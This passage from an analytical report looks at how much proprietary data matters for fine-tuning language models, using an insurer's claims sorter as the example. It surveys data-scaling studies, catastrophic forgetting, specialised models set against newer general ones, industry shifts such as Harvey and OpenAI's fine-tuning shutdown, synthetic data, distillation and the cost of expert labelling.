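| Stories and articles, Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories and articles, Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records, Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records, Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports, Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports, Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

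Training alone won in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The financial test has only 150 questions, so the gaps there are about five to seven questions. The gain from combining the two on medical records is more impressive, and medical records are similar to the data an insurer holds.

Larger models needed less rewritten text. From fitted curves, the researchers estimate that a model with 14 billion weights would match retrieval on the stories with 102 times the original number of tokens, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times. They estimate 18.5 hours for the run that used the most compute, on a single H100 chip at its theoretical top speed. Even if the real time is several times longer, most companies could afford it.

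Retrieval also helps little when no document contains the answer. The line between "moderate" and "major" may exist only as a pattern across thousands of decisions. Software could fetch similar old claims as examples, but only a limited number fit in a prompt.

### Specialised language

Companies that translate a lot of text keep translation memories, which are databases of past human translations divided into segments. In *How Much Data is Enough Data?*, Vieira, Allred and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the translation memories of an organisation in the software sector, from English into Brazilian Portuguese, Czech, German, Finnish and Korean. Models fine-tuned on 1,000 or 2,000 segments translated worse than the original model. Fine-tuning on the largest set, more than 100,000 segments, raised the average score by 13 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human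 translation, and by 25 on COMET, in which a trained model rates the quality.

A gain of 25 COMET points is very large. Two leading systems compared in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) differ by less than half a point on average when translating from English. The original Llama model must have done very badly on some of this material, so much of the gain may come from fixing basic failures.

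Other experiments needed far less data. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024), fine-tuning on 32 sentence pairs was enough for a Llama 2 model to beat three models with broader instruction training in most translation directions. The exceptions included English into Chinese and Japanese, where fine-tuning on 32 or 64 pairs did worse than putting one example in the prompt. The experiments tested general translation, but a software company also wants its own product terms and house style, and 32 sentence pairs can't include many examples of either.

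Simultaneous translation, where the model has to start translating before the sentence is finished, falls between the two. According to *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), 1,000 examples helped but were not enough for languages that were scarce in pretraining, while 10,000 gave 90% of the full dataset's performance. *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline* (2025) also reports rapid improvement up to about 10,000 examples. Between 10,000 and 100,000, the model mainly got better at deciding when to wait for more words.

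Variety may matter as much as quantity. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that translation quality rose and then fell slightly as models were trained on more human-written translations. Quality kept improving up to 1.4 million examples when the translations came from the web and were more varied, and the web-trained models scored higher in 15 of 18 comparisons.

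Even a large private dataset doesn't guarantee success. *Exploring the Effectiveness of LLM Domain Adaptation for Business IT Machine Translation* (2024) compared language models with translation models that the business software company SAP had trained in-house. The language models matched SAP's models on general text but struggled to catch up on SAP's own material, despite extensive training on carefully selected data. The most promising language model was Llama 2 13B, which is now old.

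When the pretraining data contains little text from a whole field or language, developers usually use continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues list earlier projects that used about 15 billion to 47 billion tokens for medicine, 30 billion to 520 billion for law, and up to 620 billion for code. Thirty billion tokens would be 15 million claim files of 2,000 tokens each, more than most insurers could collect. Languages can require less data. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, training on one billion tokens of raw text in six languages, and then on human-written translations, brought Llama 2 models level with leading systems.

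Continued pretraining can also reduce the number of labels needed for fine-tuning. *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (Fan, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes a Dutch model that sorts borehole descriptions by rock and soil type. Its developers continued pretraining on unlabelled descriptions, then fine-tuned on about 2,500 labelled ones. The resulting model did better than a prompted GPT-4. The unlabelled text was useful, as it was with Howard and Ruder's film reviews.

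### Rare cases

If a type of claim occurs once in a thousand, 5,000 random examples will contain about five of them, and roughly one such sample in eight will contain two or fewer. The insurer needs some of these for testing as well as training. Even if it used all five for testing and the model got every one right, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%.

Rare types of claim can add up to a large share of the work. If each of 200 rare types occurs once in a thousand claims, together they make up a fifth of all claims. The 5,000 examples would contain about five of each type, while an archive of 200,000 closed claims would contain about 200.

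Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, while keeping the number of times each useful fact appeared at 100. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful text reduced the loss at 100 appearances to a factor of two. Fine-tuning a pretrained model to sort claims is a different problem, so these factors won't carry over, but they suggest that surrounding junk text makes rare material even harder to learn.

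An insurer could give rare claims a larger share of the training set, but repeating the same five claims many times may only teach the model to recognise those five. If the fraud is well known outside the company, describing it in the prompt might work better.

### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for many abilities. If it trains only on claims, training keeps any change that lowers the loss on claims, even if it makes the model worse at arithmetic, because no training example tests arithmetic.

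Fine-tuning on a narrow task can substantially weaken a model's other abilities. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Spanish–English translation, and its average score on general tests fell by 11.0 points. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the weights that earlier abilities depend on most, reduced the drop to 1.7 points. But the model still followed instructions on formality or grammatical gender about as poorly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Only mixing in examples of these instructions preserved the skill, and this didn't help when the instructions were worded in new ways. An insurer would have to test each ability it cares about, because a good general score could hide the loss of one.

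*Minifinetuning* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) studied forgetting with 500 to 4,000 texts, or one million to eight million tokens. It measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. These are the results for a model with 1.1 billion weights trained on four million tokens of legal text.

| Method | Improvement on legal text | Worsening on general text |
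|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.9% | 0.9% |
| LoRA | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| Self-distillation | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| Half legal, half general text | 14.5% | 0.1% |

The damage here is slight even without a remedy, although average perplexity might not reveal the kind of specific loss that Scholz and colleagues found. LoRA did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, even though developers often expect it to protect a model because it trains few weights.

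In self-distillation, the model learns partly from its own earlier predictions. Belcak and colleagues keep a copy of the original model and correct its prediction for each token just enough to put the right token ahead by a set margin, here 25 percentage points. If the copy gives "moderate" a probability of 60% and the right answer, "major", 20%, ordinary fine-tuning would push "major" towards 100%. The corrected target is 57% for "major" and 32% for "moderate", and the words other than "major" keep their probabilities relative to one another. Because this target is closer to the original prediction, training disturbs less of what the model knew.

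Kaplan and colleagues used another version to teach new facts. They trained a model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the model on the unknown facts while penalising any drift from the copy's predictions. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old facts fell by about two points instead of 15. Elastic weight consolidation, which had worked well for Scholz and colleagues, hardly helped here. Kaplan and colleagues found a simpler fix for companies that want to teach a task but no facts, which is to train only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between words. The model learned to answer in the right form, picked up 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

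*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a model writes its own answers and compares them with what it would have written if it had seen an expert's example. On a tool-use task, the model succeeded 42% of the time without the example and 100% with it, which is unsurprising because the example contained the answer. More usefully, the model's predictions with the example stayed about twice as close to the original model's as those of a model fine-tuned on the examples in the ordinary way. When a model was taught three tasks in a row, it lost each skill as the next task began under ordinary fine-tuning, but kept all three under self-distillation.

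Another method is to mix in general data, so that training still covers the model's other abilities. The original pretraining data may be unavailable, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, but similar public text can replace it. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that general data can also improve performance on the new task. In small models with four million tokens of task data, adding it had the same effect as having up to 1.87 times as much task data, though only 1.09 times for code. In Llama 3 models with eight billion weights, it raised accuracy by up to 4.5% in web navigation, and by 2% on questions in Basque after training on 200 million tokens of the language. Any competitor can use the same public text to get more out of a small dataset.

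### Data needs by type of task

The amounts below are orders of magnitude from particular models and tests, and a stronger foundation model may need less.

| What the model has to learn | Approximate data needed | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, tone and answer format | 100 to 1,000 examples | Raghavendra and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Routine sorting and short answers | Hundreds to thousands of labelled examples | Je and Raffel |
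| Reasoning that pretraining already covers | About 1,000 worked solutions | Muennighoff and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| General translation between languages it knows well | Tens of sentence pairs | *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* |
| Simultaneous translation | About 10,000 examples | *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Large Language Models* |
| A company's own terminology and style in translation | 100,000 segments or more | Vieira and colleagues |
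| A case that occurs once in a thousand | 1,000 random examples for each one found | Arithmetic |
| New facts, with retrieval | One document that states each fact | Yang and colleagues |
| New facts, repeated as answers to the training questions | Tens of repetitions of each fact | Gekhman and colleagues |
| New facts, recalled as well as with retrieval | 100 to 800 rewritten tokens for each original token | Han, Kim and colleagues |
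| A whole field or language | One billion to hundreds of billions of tokens of raw text | *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*; Yang and colleagues |

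## Specialised models compared with newer general models

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 3,000 labelled claims and sells the best claims sorter on the market. A year later a new general model comes out, and a competitor matches the sorter's accuracy by giving that model a page of instructions. The fine-tuned model has lost its advantage, but the labelled claims may still be useful because the company can fine-tune the new model on them.

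### Two comparisons

To measure what domain training added, researchers can compare a specialised model with its base model, the general model its developers started from. Comparing an older specialised model with a newer general one shows a buyer which is better today, but it can't show whether domain training works, because the models also differ in age and general training, and often in size.

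Suppose fine-tuning raised the claims sorter's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the new general model reaches 92% with instructions alone. There is no longer a reason to buy the old sorter. If fine-tuning the new model on the same claims raises its accuracy to 96%, the claims still add four percentage points. If its accuracy stays at 92%, the claims are no longer useful for training, although the company can still use them for testing.

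People often compare specialised models with newer general models to judge whether fine-tuning helps. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most of the medical models tested did no better than several general ones. It warns that this isn't evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models came from different generations and had different amounts of general training.

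### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model with 50 billion parameters from scratch. It used 569 billion tokens from a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training cost at $2.67 million.

The financial documents that Bloomberg's analysts had collected over forty years are a limited test of a private archive, because a competitor could probably have put together something similar. About 82% of the financial text came from web pages, and most of the rest was other publishers' news, company filings and press releases. Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up 0.7% of the whole collection. A competitor would have had to find and clean the web pages and pay for some of the news.

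BloombergGPT beat older general models, including one with 176 billion weights, on most financial tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month Bloomberg published its paper. A few months later, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of task, with as many examples in the prompt as Bloomberg had used. They also listed the scores of smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task. The scores below are F1, except for accuracy in the last row.

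| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and social media posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Calculations from financial reports, in conversation | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons with BloombergGPT, and by 33 points on the task that needed the most reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size might be the reason. Their results show that an expensive specialised model could be behind a general one almost as soon as it appeared. They don't show whether the financial text helped BloombergGPT, because nobody in this comparison trained the same model without it.

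The small models did much better. On headlines, a fine-tuned BERT model beat GPT-4 by more than nine points. The model that was best at finding names used a conditional random field, a simple statistical method that predates large language models. It scored 82.7 after training on documents similar to the test documents, but only 17.2 after training on general text. For this task, a modest set of labels from similar documents helped more than either GPT-4's general training or Bloomberg's hundreds of billions of tokens. All these results are from 2023, and current general models may have closed some of the gaps.

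### Medical models and their base models

Medicine has many more specialised models, and researchers have compared some of them with the exact models they were built from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten medical language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Developers had built these by continuing to train Llama and Mistral models on medical text, most often research articles from the public database PubMed.

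A model's score can depend on trivial details of the prompt, so Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model. They combined up to 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of three solved examples, tried the combinations on questions outside the test, and used the one that scored highest. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference was statistically significant.

| Test | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
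|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Some of the losses came from the format of the answers. When the researchers forced the models to reply with one of the answer letters, the share of losses on medical knowledge fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, but wins didn't rise. Fine-tuning both models on the task made the medical versions look better, although the average gain on medical knowledge was only 1.6 points. The medical training made almost no difference on clinical notes, which are closer to an insurer's files than exam questions are.

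The medical models' developers had often reported much better results. Jeong and colleagues reproduced such results by choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model and counting any lead in accuracy, however small, as a win. This raised the medical models' share of wins on medical knowledge from 9.0% to 74.2% when the prompt contained no examples. In one case, the main difference between the two models' best prompt formats was whether asterisks or hash marks set off the word "Question". A company comparing its fine-tuned claims sorter with a general model should therefore spend as much effort on the general model's prompt as on its own model's.

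After fine-tuning on the task, medical models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on the older Llama 2. This would be expected if newer general models already contain more medical knowledge, but the comparison included only two Llama 3 models.

More recent medical models have done better against their base models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and gave each a win rate, a score based on how often it beat the others. Google's MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, had a higher win rate than the original at both sizes tested, with 0.378 against 0.321 at 4 billion weights and 0.502 against 0.461 at 27 billion. A third medical model, AntAngelMed, is harder to judge because the paper's text reports a gain over its base model from 0.517 to 0.552, but a table lists the two models at 0.487 and 0.489.

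Warner and colleagues chose a prompt for each set of tasks rather than for each model, which could have inflated or reduced these gains. But there is other evidence that medical training helps some models in some conditions. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that the small MedGemma diagnosed cases better than the small Gemma in most specialties. At 27 billion weights, MedGemma had no advantage over Gemma in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

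*MedMeta* (2026) tested the same family on drawing conclusions from medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but there was no significant difference when both were given the relevant documents. The paper suggests that medical training mostly improves how a model recalls and organises medical knowledge, and that a good retrieval system may be a better investment. This fits the smaller gains at 27 billion weights, since a larger model probably remembers more medicine to begin with.

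Medical training can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested whether models could critically assess research articles, and only one pair of medical and general models differed significantly.

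Nearly all this evidence concerns public medical knowledge, which the developers of general models can also train on. It is good evidence that collecting public text about a field gives only a small advantage, but weak evidence about private data. For example, no general model will learn from the internet which back operations an insurer pays for. Even so, if the advantage of private data comes from knowing such facts, the insurer may not need fine-tuning, because it can supply them through retrieval.

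### Medical models and newer general models

Warner and colleagues tested only six medical models and left out the others because they were "severely outdated". None of the six was among the ten that Jeong and colleagues had compared less than two years earlier.

The tests also included Baichuan-M2 and Baichuan-M3, medical models from a Chinese company. M3 is built on Qwen3 235B. M2 is built on Qwen2.5, which is older than the two Qwen3 models in the table.

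| Model | Win rate on checkable tasks | Win rate on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (general) | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3 235B (general) | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan-M3, 235 billion weights (medical) | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3 30B (general) | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| Baichuan-M2, 32 billion weights (medical) | 0.552 | 0.476 |

The newer Qwen3 30B had caught up with M2 on checkable tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. M2 was clearly ahead on open-ended tasks, which involved writing an answer for a patient or working out a diagnosis, and scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on them. M3 shows the same pattern against its own base model, so the advantage from domain training may last longer in writing and judgement than in answering exam questions. However, other language models graded most of the open-ended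 answers, and their scores may be biased towards certain styles.

Some finished medical products have scored lower than general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools for doctors. A later version used newer general models. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the best general model got 97.4% on exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In simulated medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools each scored about 62%.

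UpToDate is a reference work that hospitals pay for, so its tool draws on a substantial private archive. The archive wasn't enough to win these tests, but the tests have some weaknesses. General models may have seen the public exam questions in training, and AI graders marked the conversations. Critics also pointed out that the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but used programming interfaces for the general models, which can change the answers. In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Physicians marked the answers without knowing which system had written each one, and the general models won again. This is stronger evidence about which product gives better answers, though it can't show what the clinical tools would have scored without their medical content.

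### Where small specialised models win

A small specialised model can be worth buying even if a large general model is more accurate. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, a paper on MedGemma, reports that the most compute-intensive model in its comparison needed 500 times as much computing to run as MedGemma's 4-billion-weight version. MedGemma also beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. But *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that other specialised image models often performed poorly on rare types of medical image, and describes general models as a viable alternative for those.

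Specialised training can also help in languages other than English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining models on German medical text, then merged the resulting models with other versions of them. After this, a model with 7 billion weights won about 3.5 times as often as before against a general model with 24 billion. They filtered the text from a public web collection, so a competitor could do the same.

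Andrew Ng makes a similar case for small models in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*. If a large model does a job well but is too slow or expensive, a developer can distill it into a small model that matches it on that job. He also gives the example of a customer service chatbot that chooses the right action 95% of the time with a good prompt but needs to reach 99%. A company that sorts claims could also use a small model to process each one much more cheaply. But if the training data came from a large model that anyone can rent, a competitor can get the same savings.

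A company can also use both kinds of model together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, combined general language models with specialist models that each analyse a particular kind of medical data. On three clinical tasks, the combination did better than either kind alone. A company with such a system could switch to a better general model and keep its specialist models.

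### Harvey's change of approach

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has described its move towards general models. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, a page about the two companies' work together, Harvey first tried fine-tuning models and adding retrieval. Neither worked well enough for case law research, where a lawyer needs to find past decisions that support an argument. Harvey and OpenAI then built a custom version of GPT-4, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. They started with decisions from Delaware and expanded to the whole United States.

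Lawyers from ten large firms compared the custom model's answers with GPT-4's and preferred them 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete. The two companies had an interest in a good result, and the page doesn't give the number of questions the lawyers judged. Still, 97% is a very large margin over its base model. Court decisions are mostly public, so any advantage over competitors came more from being early, or from the work of Harvey's lawyers and researchers, than from exclusive data. LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (May 2024) reported that Harvey also planned to build such models for other countries' law.

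A year later, in *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings*, Harvey (2025) announced that it would add models from Anthropic and Google. General models had improved at basic legal reasoning, and seven of them now beat the Harvey system first tested less than a year before. Harvey concluded that it could concentrate on carrying out tasks, using each firm's knowledge, and working with users instead of improving basic reasoning.

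Harvey ran the seven models inside its own software, which it had adjusted for them, and tested them on its own BigLaw Bench. A law firm using the same models directly might get different results. Harvey also doesn't say that the older system in the test was the custom case law model, or that it has stopped using that model. The announcement therefore doesn't prove that a general model beat the custom one at case law research.

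Harvey's help page, from the time of GPT-5, lists only general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Grupen (2026) explains in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* that the company chooses different models for different tasks, and that using several suppliers protects customers if one has an outage. If Harvey still has an advantage, less of it can come from owning a better legal model, since its competitors can rent the same general models.

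### The closing of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and, on July 2, to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 2027. OpenAI told developers in an email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

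This explanation is plausible for teaching a model a format, which usually takes few examples anyway. It doesn't cover a rule that nobody has managed to write down, or a type of fraud that appears only in an insurer's files. Ng thought perhaps 75% of the teams he saw fine-tuning could get good results with simpler methods, but he knew of no better way for the other 25%.

OpenAI's customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. For example, OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and recommended the standard GPT-5.5 as a replacement. Customers still have their training examples but have to start again with another model. A company that fine-tunes a model with public weights can keep the result for as long as it likes, although newer models may outperform it.

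Other companies have expanded customisation. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models with public weights. Two months later, Amazon launched Nova Forge, which lets companies mix their own data with Amazon's while training versions of its Nova models. Sawers notes that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning in May 2026. He cites Laurie Voss of the AI software company Arize, who says a few companies are training models more than ever, while most work on prompts, tools and tests instead. Voss's examples of the first group include Cursor, which has trained its own coding model, Composer.

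These decisions are only indirect evidence about the value of private data. OpenAI may have closed its service because too few customers used it to justify the cost, and it gains if they switch to its newest models. Customers might also have avoided fine-tuning because it is difficult, even where it would work. Amazon and Thinking Machines get paid for training a model whether or not it turns out better than a general one. A company that sells a claims sorter can learn more by fine-tuning each new model on its labelled claims and comparing the result with the same model given a carefully written prompt.

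## Whether rivals can make or buy equivalent data

A company's labelled claims protect it only if a competitor would find them slow or expensive to replace. Suppose the claims sorter needs 2,000 examples, and an experienced adjuster takes 15 minutes to read, label and double-check each one. The work would take 500 hours and cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. Three adjusters could finish it in about a month.

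A sum that small would not keep out a serious competitor, but it would be enough only if adjusters could supply the labels on request and the competitor had 2,000 files to label. An adjuster who reads a new file can say how serious the injury looks, but it may take years to learn whether it will lead to a second operation and a lawsuit. Real files are confidential, and invented ones contain only the complications their writers thought of. Hired adjusters also cannot show how customers behave when they use the product, such as which warnings they ignore when they are busy.

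But the competitor only has to match the product's performance, so it needs no more claims than it takes for accuracy to level off. It can also get data in ways other than paying adjusters, and occasionally a court orders the owner to share its data, as happened with Google's search data.

### Examples written by a model

The cheapest substitute is to have a language model write the examples. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data per dollar spent. They trained three open models with seven or eight billion weights on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The human pairs came from existing collections, and they estimated that collecting such data again would cost $1.30 a pair. For the synthetic pairs, a small language model wrote the conversations and both answers, and a larger one voted 32 times on which answer was better. This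 cost about one cent a pair for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries.

With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. The synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. The best human data barely helped until the researchers had spent $13,000 on 10,000 pairs, at which point it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries won 59% of comparisons with a reference summary after training on $13,000 of human data, against 72% for the best synthetic run.

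Training Qwen 2.5 7B on 230 human pairs cut its win rate in the summary comparisons from 41% to 20%. It took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to bring the rate back to its starting level.

A language model judged all the comparisons. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task and agreed with each other on just 60% of the summary comparisons. The human summary data also dates from 2020, so older writing may explain some of the gap. For the claims sorter, a bigger problem is that language models are already good at picking the more helpful of two answers. An adjuster's label costs about $25 instead of $1.30, but it may contain information the model lacks.

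For classification tasks, human-labelled data seems to keep its value for longer than synthetic data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that up to 100 synthetic examples worked about as well for fine-tuning as human-labelled ones. Beyond that, performance began to level off with synthetic examples but kept rising with human-labelled ones. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% for languages with plenty of text and up to 10% for others. In an older test, listed in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), 3,000 human-labelled sentences from film reviews gave 88% accuracy and cost $221 to $300. Twice as many sentences from GPT-3 gave 76% accuracy and cost about $29.

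One problem with synthetic data is that it is repetitive. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports many near-duplicates among generated examples. In two grammar-labelling tasks, the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data to get as many usable examples as the human dataset had.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing human and synthetic data, and the mixture usually did worse than the better kind alone. However, every mixture contained at least 9,500 human pairs. A newcomer is more likely to have few human labels, as in an experiment in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) on sorting social media comments by emotion. There, a limited set of human-labeled comments plus synthetic ones worked almost as well as the full human set. A newcomer could pay adjusters $2,500 for 100 labels and have a model write variations on them.

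But a model can't label examples correctly if it hasn't learned the rule. If it can't distinguish this insurer's "moderate" from its "major", a million synthetic examples will mostly repeat the model's mistakes.

### Distillation from a stronger model

A competitor may also train on the answers of a product it wants to match. In the best-known early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its ability, much as the LIMA-trained model did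 in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment.

DeepSeek's results two years later were much better. It used the 800,000 examples from its own model R1 to bring a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 72.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, close to R1's 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that a model of the same size reached only 47.0% when the company trained it directly with reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. Even a model with seven billion weights scored 55.5% after training on R1's answers.

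DeepSeek started with stronger base models than Gudibande and colleagues did, and most of its examples were long worked solutions, which show the reasoning as well as the answer. The examples also concentrated on subjects such as mathematics and code, where a program can discard many of the wrong solutions. Gudibande and colleagues were trying to copy a general assistant. A claims sorter does one narrow job, so a rival has a better chance of copying it than their headline result suggests.

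By 2026, US developers were treating distillation as a serious commercial threat. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, some prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it score answers against a set of criteria, which would give the copier a grader for reinforcement fine-tuning. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

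In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek allegedly copied to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1, so part of the list must be wrong or refer to later versions. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published the same month, describes an operation to extract the private reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before answering.

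These accounts come from competitors and their government. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models. Distillation is also a standard method that the accusers use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where ordinary practice ends.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut harvested data by about 90% to 99%. Martindale notes that it is harder to stop copiers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

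These defences would do little to protect the claims sorter. Anthropic looks for enormous numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. A competitor that wanted 2,000 labels could send 2,000 claims through one customer's account over a few weeks, which would look like ordinary use. The contract would probably forbid this, but the company would have trouble noticing it. The competitor would still need claim files, but it wouldn't have to wait for the claims to close, because the sorter's answers would already reflect what it had learned from old cases.

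### Hired experts and simulated workplaces

Pay for experts who train AI varies so much that $100 an hour is only a rough middle figure. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists in one specialty and up to $120 for software engineers. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 across hiring platforms in early December 2026.

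The buyer also pays the middleman. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that rate, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the customer about $150.

The estimate of 15 minutes per example may be further off than the wage estimate. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a Mercor project in which each worker wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Every task took hours. The table shows what 2,000 examples would cost under different assumptions, using four hours for the longer tasks.

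| Time per example | Hourly cost | Cost of 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $24 | $12,000 |
| 15 minutes | $100 | $50,000 |
| 15 minutes | $150, including the middleman | $75,000 |
| 15 minutes | $400 | $200,000 |
| 4 hours | $100 | $800,000 |

Simple labels for claims are cheap to replace, but a set of example letters to claimants, each with its own marking scheme, could cost 16 times as much. A well-funded startup could afford even $800,000, but it would probably not spend that on a small market.

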